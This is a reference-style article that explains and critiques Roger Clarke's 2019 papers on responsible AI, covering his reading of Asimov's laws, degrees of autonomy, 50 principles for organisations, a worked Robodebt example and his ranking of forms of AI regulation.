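# Roger Clarke's 2019 papers on responsible AI principles and regulation

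## From Asimov's laws to the threats Clarke saw in AI

"Responsible AI" usually refers to efforts to define what the makers and users of artificial intelligence owe to the people it affects. In August 2019, Roger Clarke, an Australian scholar of information systems, published three linked articles on the subject in one issue of the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. Clarke is an independent consultant in Canberra. UNSW's staff profile, *Dr Roger Clarke*, lists him as a visiting professor of law there and of computer science at the Australian National University. He was a founding director of the Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaigning group formed in 1987, and chaired it for eight years, according to iTnews' *Australian Privacy Foundation to lose long-term chair*. His articles reflect that background and look at AI mostly from the perspective of the people it affects.

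*Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examines what it is about AI that calls for controls. *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* sets out a risk process and 50 principles for well-meaning organisations. *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (2019) considers which form of regulation would bind everyone else, and argues for co-regulation, in which a statute sets principles and penalties and the affected groups negotiate the detailed code. The journal printed the articles in reverse order, so the conclusion comes first, with regulation on pages 398–409, principles on 410–422 and threats on 423–433.

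### Asimov's laws as an engineering exercise

Clarke had approached the problem of control differently a quarter of a century earlier. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) read Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a thought experiment about whether engineers could control a machine by building a short list of ranked rules into it.

Asimov formulated three laws of robotics in 1940. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

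Much of the trouble with Asimov's laws comes from ambiguous words. In one story that Clarke examines, a robot is told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". It is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of an experiment. The word "harm" causes worse problems. A mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injuries, so it tells people what they want to hear. Whoever defines "human" for the robot also decides whom the First Law protects, as Asimov's own robots conclude in a late novel.

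Asimov's laws can conflict even though they are ranked. In "Runaround", the story that introduced them, a robot has a weak order to approach a dangerous spot and a strong drive to stay away from it, so it circles the spot at the distance where the two balance. A robot could get stuck in the same way under the First Law alone if two people were in equal danger. It can escape by choosing arbitrarily, but then its owners give up some of the control that the laws were meant to secure.

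The deeper difficulty is that robots need judgement to apply the laws. Almost any action carries some risk to somebody, so a useful robot has to decide how far it may bend the rules. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a small girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. Later robots weigh one life against several, and they just count people because finer comparisons would take too long. Judgement also requires knowledge. In another story, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, a second robot serves it, and a person dies of poison, although neither robot has knowingly broken a law.

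Asimov tried to fix his laws in 1985 by adding a "Zeroth Law" that placed humanity above any individual human. Clarke thought this made matters harder. Nobody can point to "humanity" as they can point to a person, estimates of harm are less reliable for large groups than for one person, and robots that take charge of humanity's interests end up managing people.

Clarke then wrote out the rules implied in Asimov's stories. The extended set opens with a Meta-Law, under which a robot may act only if its actions are subject to the Laws. The Zeroth and First Laws follow, and then, in order of priority, obedience to humans, obedience to a supervising robot, protection of that supervisor, and self-preservation. Law Four requires a robot to carry out its programmed duties, and a Procreation Law forbids it to help build any robot that is not subject to the Laws. The original three laws had grown into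 a legal code, and Clarke did not offer it as a solution. He expected that any real version would have to come out of a political process, which would probably produce generalities that no engineer could program.

The study concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Fiction is weak evidence for so broad a claim. A story can expose a gap in a rule, but it cannot show how often that gap would affect a real machine, or rule out every other way of shaping a machine's behaviour. Elsewhere the study is less certain, calling the weaknesses only "likely" or "probably inherent" in such codes. Clarke's 2019 regulation paper drops these qualifications and cites the study as showing that Asimov had "comprehensively demonstrated the futility of the idea".

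Once rules for machines are rejected, the duties fall on organisations. The older study had already suggested using the content of the Laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain systems. It also noted that the manufacturer in Asimov's world usually keeps ownership of the robots, which makes liability fairly easy to assign, and recommended that real legislators settle liability before harm occurs. In 2019 Clarke proposed legal requirements for the organisations that research, invent, develop, distribute and apply AI.

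### One sentence of concern, four technologies

Clarke uses "artefact" to mean any human-made thing, here a device or a program. An artefact counts as intelligent if it perceives and understands relevant parts of its surroundings, has goals, and formulates actions to achieve them. The threats paper excludes warfare but covers policing and domestic security.

Clarke lists some of the fears people have about AI, including the loss of paid work, the domination of the weak by the powerful and the loss of meaning in human life. He finds these fears keenly felt but vague, and replaces them with a statement that he thinks can guide behaviour. He says that AI gives rise to "errors of inference, of decision and of action". These errors come from artefacts that operate more or less independently, nobody can explain them rationally, and they may be "incapable of investigation, correction and reparation".

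Clarke (2026) reworded the sentence in a January opinion piece, *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'*, and removed independence from the definition. Independence now appears in a second sentence as something that increases the harm from errors as people delegate more to artefacts. This version is better because a program that only advises a loan officer can also produce an error that nobody can explain.

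Clarke's 2019 argument draws on four technologies. Robotics joins a computer to sensors and machinery, and by then it had spread from factories to roads and airspace. Cyborgisation means enhancing a person with devices. Clarke counts heart pacemakers as AI, along with artificial knees whose software keeps the wearer balanced, but not spectacles. Rule-based expert systems store human expertise as if–then statements and apply them to a case, such as whether someone qualifies for citizenship or credit. Neural networks consist of many simple computing nodes, and training on data determines the numerical weights of the connections between them.

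Decisions made by expert systems are harder to explain than those made by conventional programs, and decisions made by neural networks are harder still. A conventional program contains a procedure for solving a problem, which an auditor can read. An expert system contains only a description of a field, though an auditor may still be able to find out which rules were applied to which data if the software keeps a record. A neural network need not contain even a description of the field, because its model of the world is implicit in the weights. Clarke illustrates the difference with Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. A test case took years to reach a senior court, but because the software was conventional, the scheme's opponents could then expose its faulty logic.

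### Five factors behind the errors

Clarke traces the concern to five factors: the autonomy of artefacts, assumptions about data, assumptions about inference, opaqueness, and what he calls irresponsibility.

An automated device follows a predetermined procedure, while an autonomous one can to some extent decide and act independently. Autonomy comes in layers. In an aircraft, software holds the craft level without the pilot noticing, other software keeps it on course, and some aircraft can avoid collisions or land by themselves, but people nearly always choose the mission. The practical question is how much control to hand over at each layer. Clarke adapts earlier engineering scales into seven degrees of autonomy. His table has no examples, so the last column here adds some.

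| Degree | What the artefact does | What the human controller does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Acts | An operator chooses a drone's mission |
| 2 | Analyses options | Decides among them | A program calculates repayments under several loan terms |
| 3 | Advises on options | Decides among them | A route planner lists three routes with the drawbacks of each |
| 4 | Recommends an action | Approves or rejects it | A diagnostic program proposes a test that a doctor must order |
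| 5 | Gives notice of an action it is about to take | Can veto it | A drone signals that it will turn back unless the pilot objects |
| 6 | Acts and informs | Can interrupt or cancel | An autopilot changes course and tells the pilot, who can take over |
| 7 | Acts | Nothing | Software corrects an aircraft's tilt faster than a pilot could react |

Degrees 1 to 4 are decision support, and from degree 5 upwards the artefact makes the decision. Clarke accepts degree 7 where events move too fast for conscious human involvement. For important decisions full of ambiguity and conflicting values, he points to degree 1, arguing that artefacts can't deal with them. In *The Re-Conception of AI*, Clarke (2023) cut the scale to six levels by dropping the row in which the artefact does nothing, so "level 1" in that article means analysing options.

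Data can be inaccurate, out of date, or linked to the wrong person, and it can fail to mean what the analyst supposes. Merging several sources creates further problems because each had its own definitions and standards. Cleaning the data removes old errors but introduces new ones. Clarke accepts that, as enthusiasts claim, errors even out with enough data in specific circumstances, but he calls this claim "a magical incantation" in most cases.

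Sound data may still be the wrong kind for the method. Powerful statistical tools generally assume a scale with equal steps and a true zero, on which 20 is twice 10. Ratings such as "good, better, best" have only an order. An analyst who codes them as 1, 2 and 3 for such a tool is making up information, as is one who fills gaps in the records. Clarke therefore wants independent analysis and certification before anybody relies on an inference method for decisions with material consequences. This is a strict demand, and the paper does not measure how often these faults spoil real decisions.

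Opaqueness makes such errors hard to correct. If nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a result, the person it affects has no basis for contesting it. Organisations also behave worse when they know they cannot be blamed. Systems that keep learning add a further difficulty, because they may give the same case a different answer next month. Clarke points to existing law on these problems, in the old principles of natural justice and the European Union's data protection regulation. Since 2018, the regulation has required "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, though he thought the scope of that duty was unclear.

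The threat of irresponsibility concerns who is accountable for the result. Clarke objects that public discussion lumps together everyone involved, from laboratory research to use in the field, which lets each of them blame the others. He instead divides that process into five phases.

| Phase | What it produces | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI technology | Researchers |
| Invention | Artefacts that embody the technology | Research and development engineers |
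| Innovation | Systems that incorporate the artefacts | Developers |
| Dissemination | Installed systems | Purveyors (those who supply the systems) |
| Application | Impacts on the world | Users |

"Users" are whoever puts the system to work. A short version of the principles paper, which Clarke (2019) posted that February, lists them as user organisations and individuals. Clarke uses the term "usee" for someone who is affected by a system but doesn't use it, such as a person in a credit bureau's files. The table has no row for usees. Every group in the table bears moral responsibility, and Clarke wants legal duties to match each role. He leaves open how to divide the blame when a researcher's method, a developer's shortcut and a bank's carelessness all contribute to one wrongful refusal of credit. A large AI company may also fall into four of the five rows.

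### Machines that complement people, and computers that act

Clarke objects partly to the aim of the field. He doubts the value of copying human intelligence in a world of more than seven billion people, many of them under-employed. He also questions the aim of superior intelligence, because it is unclear whether human intelligence could reliably say what "superior" means. He proposes instead "complementary artefact intelligence", which does well what people do poorly or cannot do at all, works within systems that include both people and artefacts, and deals effectively, efficiently and adaptably with both. Together with human intelligence, it yields "augmented intelligence".

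This idea comes almost unchanged from Clarke's Asimov study. He argued there that robots and people would each keep their own comparative advantages for the foreseeable future, so he called for "complementary intelligence" in place of "the chimera of unneeded artificial intelligence".

The appeal to the number of people is the weak part of the case. Seven billion people do not include enough specialists, and a patient who cannot reach a doctor gains a good deal from a machine that copies one. The definition also becomes weaker as machines improve, because people then do more things poorly by comparison, and complementing people gradually becomes replacing them unless designers take the other two conditions seriously.

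Clarke adopted the word "intellectics", which Wolfgang Bibel had used since 1980 for AI combined with cognitive science, to cover artefacts that go beyond drawing inferences and take autonomous action in the real world. He sums up the change of focus as a move from "machines that think" to "computers that do". The threshold for autonomy falls between degrees 4 and 5 of the scale. At degree 4, the artefact cannot proceed until a human accepts its recommendation. At degree 5, it proceeds unless a human stops it, which counts as autonomy even if the human gets fair warning.

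The test is easy to apply because it covers only formal powers. A system formally remains at degree 4 even if a clerk approves hundreds of its recommendations an hour with little scrutiny. Clarke acknowledged a similar problem in 2023, when he wrote that an artefact might unduly influence a decision even at the levels where the human is in charge.

Clarke's 2023 article replaces "intellectics" with "augmented capability", meaning the joint mental and physical powers of people and of machines that complement them. The new term describes something to build rather than something to watch closely. In January 2026, Clarke kept both this term and "complementary artefact intelligence". His 2023 advice is also firmer than before. Where a decision involves uncertainty and conflicts of value, he says organisations should avoid AI that cannot give reasons, confine it to analysing options, or pass its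 output to sceptical decision-makers. The last option needs safeguards to prevent, detect or limit harm, and the system's proponents should accept liability if those safeguards fail.

### The doubts of 2019 in 2026

In 2019 Clarke called neural networks "unproven techniques". He thought the label should stand until people found, and routinely applied, ways to assess the data, the training and the implicit model, and to validate the results "both logically and empirically". In 2023 he forecast "another hard AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest like those of earlier decades. No such winter had come by December 2026.

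The empirical half of that condition is easier to meet. A developer can try a system on cases with known answers and compare its score with that of people doing the same work. In the 2019 paper, Clarke allowed that purely empirical techniques might win wide acceptance if they proved more effective than theory or human decision-makers. The logical half calls for reasons, and a patient whom a diagnostic program has failed cannot learn from its high score what went wrong or who will put it right. In January 2026 Clarke judged that "explainable AI", the research field that tries to supply such reasons, had made little or no progress.

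Clarke also saw "little prospect of public acceptance even of revocable automated decision-making" where decisions are less structured. This is a prediction about people, so the accuracy of the systems cannot settle it. It also conflates accepting such decisions with being subject to them. The same paper reports that agencies, lenders, insurers and employers were already subjecting people to AI-based decisions that they could not effectively appeal, so such decisions had spread without first gaining public acceptance. In January 2026 Clarke still found "widespread distaste" for some kinds of decision by artefacts, which seems compatible with many people being subject to them.

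Software agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, are hard to place on the scale. If a human must approve a coding agent's change before it takes effect, the agent is at degree 4 and has no autonomy by the threshold test. If the human can only intervene, it is at degree 5 or 6. Within the task, however, the agent may open files, run programs and revise its own work without anyone approving each step, which is degree 6 or 7. Clarke's treatment of aircraft handles this better than a single number would, because it assigns a degree to each layer of the work, so one machine can have several degrees at once.

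## How an organisation should assess an AI project

Clarke (2019), in *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI*, advises organisations that want to use AI responsibly not to rely on business ethics. Nobody has uncontested authority to lay down ethical norms, so every norm is open to debate. Philosophers seldom turn their norms into practical instructions, which gives organisations "endless excuses for inaction". Company directors must also act in the best interests of their company, so they can consider wider ethical questions only where there is a business case for doing so. In practice, large customers and suppliers are the outsiders most likely to get their attention.

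The complaint about authority applies equally to Clarke's alternative. He calls his 50 principles "expressions of moral obligations", says that no authority can impose them, and accepts that all of them are contestable. Ethics also supplies much of their content, since eight of the 30 documents they are based on are statements of ethics for technology, and norms such as proportionality and redress recur in those eight. Clarke's case is stronger against ethics without a procedure, because none of the eight contains an explicit instruction for an organisation to identify its stakeholders.

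Directors' duties limit Clarke's approach too, because a board still needs a reason to pay for it. His reason is that people harmed by AI learn to distrust it and oppose its use, which hurts the organisations behind it. This is itself a business case, and it is weakest where the people harmed have little power to retaliate. It also has little relevance to government departments, which have no company to protect. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) concluded from the failure of one department's automated scheme that institutions need a strong culture of ethics as well as systems for accountability. Clarke's introduction also calls for an "appropriate culture", so his position is closer to theirs than his attack on ethics suggests.

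### Assessing the risks once for each group

Clarke builds on the risk assessment that many organisations already use for computer security. The conventional process has three phases.

1. **Analyse.** The organisation defines its objectives and constraints. It identifies stakeholders, the assets and values at stake, and the kinds of harm that could occur. It then looks for threats and for vulnerabilities that would let them do damage, notes the existing safeguards, and ranks the risks that remain.
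2. **Design.** It lists alternative safeguards, compares them with its objectives and constraints, and selects or adapts a design.
3. **Do.** It plans the changes, makes them and reviews the result.

The organisation aims to spend a modest, certain amount on safeguards to avoid a loss that may never happen but could be much larger. It can also accept a risk, share it, or avoid it by dropping the activity.

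This process already identifies stakeholders, but it counts harm to them only where it could also harm the organisation. A lender, for example, would treat wrongly refusing someone a loan as a risk that the applicant will complain. If a complaint is unlikely, the lender would rate the risk as small.

In Clarke's version of the analysis phase, the organisation still begins by defining its objectives (step 1.1) and identifying stakeholders (step 1.2). It then carries out steps 1.3 to 1.7 for itself and repeats them for each stakeholder group. These steps cover objectives and constraints, assets and possible harms, threats, existing safeguards, and remaining risks. It uses all the assessments in a single design phase. In the lending example, the assessment for the borrower would start from the need for a home or a car, and the refusal would be a serious harm whether or not anyone complained.

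Clarke supports the change with three propositions. The first is that to use AI responsibly, an organisation must list everyone its project may affect and also understand their needs and interests. The second is that a risk assessment reflecting those interests has to be broader than the usual internal one. Clarke points to environmental and privacy impact assessments as precedents. The third is that the organisation's own assessment needs a companion assessment from the perspective of each affected group.

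The list of groups can be long. For driverless vehicles, Clarke includes passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians, and taxi, courier and truck drivers, along with the drivers' employers and unions. Where a group is very large, he suggests that advocacy organisations speak for it.

Stakeholders could run their own studies and send the results to the organisation. Clarke thinks this may work badly, because stakeholders have less information, money and power than the organisation, and may see the world so differently that it cannot absorb what they report. He suggests that the organisation run the studies itself and deal with stakeholders directly. It would then understand their needs well enough to build them into the design, without enormous cost and "with the minimum harm to its own interests".

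The weakness of this arrangement is that the organisation decides who counts as a stakeholder, who speaks for them and which design is chosen. It also sets the project's objectives before identifying the other stakeholders. Each group later defines its own objectives, but Clarke gives no rule for weighing these against the organisation's, so the organisation's could prevail every time, even in a thorough assessment.

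Clarke's main precedent has the same problem. In 2019 he suggested medical implants as a good model because manufacturers run pilot studies with patients, their advocates and health professionals. Within months, in a short guide for professionals called *Principles for Responsible AI* (Clarke, 2020), he acknowledged that investigative journalists had cast considerable doubt on how well the implant industry protected patients. Some of his principles would partly remedy this. Under Principle 1.5, for example, organisations should publish enough information for stakeholders to conduct their own assessments, which would let outsiders check the official one.

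### The 10 Themes and 50 Principles

An analyst who has never claimed a benefit or been refused a loan may not know what to look for when assessing the risks to people who have. Clarke's principles are meant to help, especially with identifying assets, harms, threats and safeguards. He words each principle as an instruction and groups them under 10 Themes.

| Theme | Number of principles | One thing it requires |
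|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess positive and negative impacts and implications | 9 | Show that the promised benefits are achievable (1.3) |
| 2. Complement humans | 2 | Design AI as an aid to people (2.1) |
| 3. Ensure human control | 7 | Avoid deceiving people (3.6) |
| 4. Ensure human safety and wellbeing | 6 | Avoid manipulating vulnerable people (4.6) |
| 5. Ensure consistency with human values and human rights | 6 | Interfere with rights no more than is justified (5.6) |
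| 6. Deliver transparency and auditability | 3 | Keep records from which others can reconstruct a decision (6.2) |
| 7. Embed quality assurance | 9 | Draw no inferences with unvalidated techniques (7.6) |
| 8. Exhibit robustness and resilience | 4 | Recover promptly from incidents (8.4) |
| 9. Ensure accountability for obligations | 2 | Make the responsible organisation easy to find (9.1) |
| 10. Enforce, and accept enforcement of, liabilities and sanctions | 2 | Comply with outside complaints and appeals processes (10.2) |

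The principles apply in all five phases from research to use, but their requirements change from phase to phase. For transparency, for example, researchers and inventors must understand their own technology and be able to explain it to developers, while an organisation that uses the finished system must make each decision understandable to the people it affects. Clarke calls transparency "Theme 7" in this passage, but it is Theme 6 in his list.

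Several principles would change how most projects run. Principle 1.4 requires the organisation to conduct the assessment from all stakeholders' perspectives, and 1.9 requires it to consider less harmful ways of reaching the same objective. Under 2.2, designers should avoid replacing people with independent systems unless the systems are demonstrably more capable, and even then the result must complement human abilities. Principle 6.3 entitles people to know about inferences, decisions and actions that affect them, and to an explanation they can understand. Principle 9.2 requires effective complaints, appeals and redress.

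Principle 3.5 requires "human review of inferences and decisions prior to action being taken". Read literally, it forbids software that steadies an aircraft faster than a pilot could, though Clarke accepts such software elsewhere. Discussing a neighbouring principle in the 2020 guide, Clarke wrote that designers must draw a line somewhere between keeping a vehicle's steering steady and deciding whether a defendant is guilty, but he did not say where.

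Under Principle 3.7, organisations should avoid making services conditional on people accepting AI. A shop could comply by keeping a staffed counter. Complying would be more expensive for a welfare agency, because its clients cannot go elsewhere and it would have to maintain a full manual alternative.

### A worked example: Robodebt

Clarke's paper does not take a project through the whole process. The example below, written for this reference, applies the process to Robodebt, Australia's welfare-debt scheme. Robodebt's software followed fixed rules, so the example tests how the process handles data and decisions without the added opacity of neural networks.

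The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme came about and what it did. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on an Australian law blog, reprints much of its overview. The welfare agency compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what recipients had declared. If the figures differed, it told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole tax year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

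Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. The software divides the year's earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and calculates an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, so it records A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, using invented round figures, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, the agency would demand A$5,200 from a person who owes nothing, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would add A$520.

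The yearly income in this example is correct, but the error comes from using it to work out fortnightly income. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially likely to fail for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Clarke's process would put the agency's assessment beside the recipient's:

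| Step | Agency | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Objectives and constraints | Recover overpayments cheaply and within the law | Keep the support due in fortnights without work, with little time or money to argue |
| 1.4 Assets, values and harm | Public money and trust; harm from refunds and lawsuits | Income and peace of mind; harm from a false debt, a penalty and debt collectors |
| 1.5 Threats and vulnerabilities | Yearly data cannot show fortnightly earnings | The letter goes to an old address, or payslips from years ago are gone |
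| 1.6 Existing safeguards | Staff check files and ask employers for details | A staff member can hear the explanation before a debt arises |
| 1.7 Remaining risks | Large numbers of unlawful debts if staff no longer check | The agency treats silence as proof of a debt |

An unanswered letter means different things in the two columns. An agency looking for savings may think the recipient has no defence. But recipients can have many innocent reasons for not replying, and the agency had evidence that silence would be common, since only about 40 per cent of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. The agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, while the scheme went back about five years. The designers also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, according to the Royal Commission, 76 per cent of the people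 who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

The agency would have caught the error before launch by following several of Clarke's principles. Principle 7.2 requires data to be relevant as well as accurate, and yearly income was not relevant. Principle 7.7 requires the organisation to test its results, and a trial on a few people with known payslips would have produced the A$1,000 that nobody had earned. Principle 1.6 would have required the agency to consult welfare groups, which it did not do. One such group, the Australian Council of Social Service, pointed out the averaging error in a letter to the minister in December 2016.

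Following Principle 1.9 would have returned the agency to its earlier practice, in which a mismatch only prompted a staff member to investigate. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, whereas the automated scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. That difference made automation appealing, but it also made Principle 3.5 expensive to follow, since the planned savings depended on removing staff from the process. Later in the process, Principle 6.3 would have given recipients an explanation of the calculation, which the debt notices lacked, and Principle 9.2 would have given them a workable way to challenge it.

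Some of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations closely match these principles. The Commission wanted the government to consult advocacy bodies before changing the social security system, explain automated decisions in plain language, and give people a clear path to review. It also went beyond an internal process by proposing that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and that a public body have the power to audit them.

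Those outside checks matter because officials already knew of the problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might not comply with the law, and policy advisers warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled that department while it was preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the government's complaints investigator, in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. A recipient's assessment would have described the harm more vividly, but the people willing to hide legal advice could have hidden the assessment too. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongfully recovered more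 than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

### When the principles conflict

Clarke's principles, like Asimov's laws, are vague in places and can conflict, and Clarke does not rank them. In the 2020 guide, he used the robot Robbie's rough rescue of a child to show that performing an intended function (principle 7.1) can conflict with physical safety (4.1). He also noted that principle 3.7, on not making services conditional on AI, makes little sense to a patient asking for a pacemaker.

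Clarke replies that the principles are guidelines and "not a recipe". Organisations have to recognise conflicts and make trade-offs, consulting stakeholders and regulators on the most important ones. This answers part of the objection, because Asimov's robots had to apply their laws by themselves, while Clarke's principles are for people, who can discuss a hard case and be held accountable for the result. In *Guidelines for the Responsible Business Use of AI* (2019), a working paper behind the article, Clarke also argued that nobody had a way to program values into artefacts. Training on human feedback has since given developers some influence over how a model behaves, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as they intend.

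Robodebt illustrates such a trade-off, because the more thoroughly the agency checks its figures, the more it intrudes on people's privacy. To avoid averaging, it needs to know what the person earned in each fortnight, and principle 7.2, on data quality, supports asking the employer. But that request may reveal that the person has been on benefits. The Royal Commission found that embarrassment about this was one reason some recipients were reluctant to contact employers themselves. Principle 5.4 protects privacy and reputation, and 3.3 calls for collecting as little personal data as possible.

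A reasonable compromise would be to ask the recipient first, approach the employer only if a substantial discrepancy remains, and drop the claim if neither can supply reliable figures. Principle 5.6, which limits interference to what is justified, supports this order. The agency would fail to recover some genuine debts, and the principles give no guidance on how many it should accept losing. An agency under pressure to save money could cite efficient performance under 7.1 to justify a much harsher approach. Human judgement makes the principles more workable than Asimov's laws, but it also lets the organisation resolve conflicts in its own favour.

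### The principles for generative AI

Clarke (2025), in *Principles for the Responsible Application of Generative AI*, applied the same scheme to systems that produce text in response to requests. He kept the 10 Themes and 50 Principles and added a second column for the person using the system. In that column, Principle 1.1, on understanding a project's purposes and context, becomes "Think before making a request". Users should sign off on inferences, decisions and actions to make clear that they are responsible for them. When they test results, they should remember that these systems make different kinds of mistakes than people do.

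Clarke also changed some of the original wording. Under the 2019 version of principle 1.7, organisations were to reflect stakeholders' "justified concerns" in the design, which left the organisation to decide which concerns were justified. The 2025 version drops that qualification. In principle 3.7, Clarke now objects to making services conditional on "obscure" systems and opaque decisions, so an agency could require people to deal with an AI system if the agency could explain how it worked. This change makes the principle easier to follow and removes much of the conflict over pacemakers.

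Some of the new advice is less practical than the old. The principles on physical and psychological safety both become an instruction to avoid doing bad things to other people. Under 1.2, users should ask whether their action is "the right thing to do". Clarke had dismissed this kind of open ethical question in 2019 as a poor guide for organisations.

Under the new version of 2.1, users should treat generative AI as a tool rather than delegate work to it as an autonomous device. This suits the text-only chatbots that the article covers, but it is much harder to reconcile with coding agents, which are meant to take over long tasks.

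The greatest change is a set of prohibitions. Users should not use systems that cannot provide clear explanations (6.2), or generative AI whose workings or data are opaque (7.1 and 7.2). Clarke argues in the same article that these systems generally cannot explain their output, so a literal reading would rule out almost all of them and leave little use for the advice on checking their responses. His stated reason, that users need a rationale they can give to the people affected and to regulators, suggests a narrower ban. Such a rationale matters when a welfare officer relies on a chatbot to decide a claim, but hardly at all when someone asks it for help with a crossword.

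## Choosing a form of regulation for AI

Organisations can choose whether to follow Clarke's risk process, and he thought it very unlikely that all of them would act responsibly. In his third paper, he looks for a way to control those that don't. He defines regulation as "the exercise of control over the behaviours of entities", which includes pressures that nobody designed, such as competition and bad publicity. He therefore begins by asking what those pressures and the existing laws fail to do.

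### What markets and existing laws leave undone

Clarke calls pressures that nobody designed natural controls. Investors withhold money from a technology they doubt. High costs or missing infrastructure can also stop it, as when nineteenth-century metalworking could not support Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Competitors, customers, employees and insurers resist a technology that threatens their interests, and a bad reputation can keep buyers away.

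Clarke uses Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as a case study of reputation as a natural control. The aircraft had a stall-prevention feature that pilots could not override in practice, and it was grounded after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people. The case is weak evidence that natural controls work. The reputational pressure came after the deaths, and Clarke's source for the suspension is an emergency order from the US aviation regulator, which is a formal legal measure.

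Clarke argues that natural controls are weakest where the public cannot see a technology operating, where the system is complex, or where a few powerful players dominate. He considers them insufficient for AI and gives three economic grounds for intervening. He cites the lack of any meaningful self-regulation as evidence of market failure, and organisations that naively accept what AI's promoters tell them as evidence of irrationality. His evidence of unfairness is that people cannot effectively appeal against some automated decisions on credit and welfare. The unfairness argument is the most convincing, because most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. The market failure argument is nearly circular, since a lack of self-regulation is a failure only if something already needs regulating.

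Governments can also strengthen natural controls. Clarke suggests strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault, for the operators of drones and driverless cars. Operators who expect to pay for every accident have a reason to assess the risks carefully.

Many existing laws already apply to AI, including those on contracts, negligence, product liability, discrimination and data protection. But nobody knows how courts will apply them to a new technology until a dispute arises. That uncertainty deters some innovators, and people who suffer harm may find the courts slow, expensive or useless.

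Laws written specifically for AI added little in 2019. South Korea's 2008 statute on intelligent robots mentions an ethics charter for developers, manufacturers and users, but Clarke found no sign that the charter existed. Laws on driverless vehicles mostly helped the industry. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the EU's 2024 statute of that name, likewise describes older legislation as insufficient for AI.

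### Acting before the harm

Parliaments seldom regulate a technology before people start using it. Clarke blames poor understanding, a preference for new business over social concerns, and innovative companies' ability to lobby better than consumers. He justifies earlier action with the precautionary principle, which has a strong and a weak form.

The strong form of the precautionary principle appears in some environmental laws. It requires the authorities to act to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that an activity may cause, when that harm is scientifically plausible but uncertain. The weak form is only an ethical norm about the burden of proof. If people suspect that an action is harmful, and there is no scientific consensus that it is harmless, those who take the action must justify it.

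Clarke's February 2019 draft quoted an older version of the precautionary principle, the 1998 Wingspread statement. It covers threats to human health or the environment, so a wrongly refused loan would hardly qualify. The strong form in the published paper suits AI better because it covers any "morally unacceptable harm". Clarke took it from a 2006 Australian court case. In *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, Hemphill and Longstreet (2023) trace almost the same wording to a UNESCO ethics commission.

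Clarke argues that AI's threats are substantial and easy to identify. For readers who disagree, he adds that AI's proponents predict an impact so large that at least the weak form of the precautionary principle must apply. This second argument is incomplete, because a large impact may be beneficial and the weak form requires a suspicion of harm. Clarke's first paper supports that suspicion better than the proponents' predictions do.

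Hemphill and Longstreet object that the precautionary principle tries to remove most hypothetical risks in advance and so obstructs useful innovation. Delay does harm some people, such as patients whom a new diagnostic tool would have helped. But the objection applies more to bans than to Clarke's proposal. He uses the principle to justify negotiated rules, and his only example of an outright ban is on fully autonomous passenger flight. A harder problem is that neither form of the principle specifies how much precaution is enough.

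### The hierarchy of regulatory forms

Clarke ranks the forms of regulation by how formal they are, starting with natural controls.

| Form | What it is | One of Clarke's examples | His judgement for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural controls | Pressures already present in markets and society | Fear after plane crashes may stall autonomous flight | Insufficient, though they help |
| Infrastructural regulation | Limits built into the technology | The governor that controls a steam engine | Useful in medical devices, but makers elsewhere neglect it |
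| Organisational self-regulation | An organisation's own code or charter | Google's AI principles of 2018 | Ineffective unless the people it should protect have power, or stricter law threatens |
| Industry self-regulation | Rules that an industry sets for its members | TRUSTe, a privacy seal that Clarke calls deceptive | Ineffective without a strong industry structure and real penalties |
| Meta-regulation | Self-regulation that the law requires or recognises | The media exemption in Australia's Privacy Act | Unlikely to work in so complex a field |
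| Co-regulation | A statute plus a detailed code that all groups negotiate | Australia's broadcasting codes | The best prospect, if the design is complete |
| Formal law | Statutes, with courts and regulators to apply them | A ban on fully autonomous passenger flights | Right for a few clear prohibitions, otherwise slow and open to lobbying |

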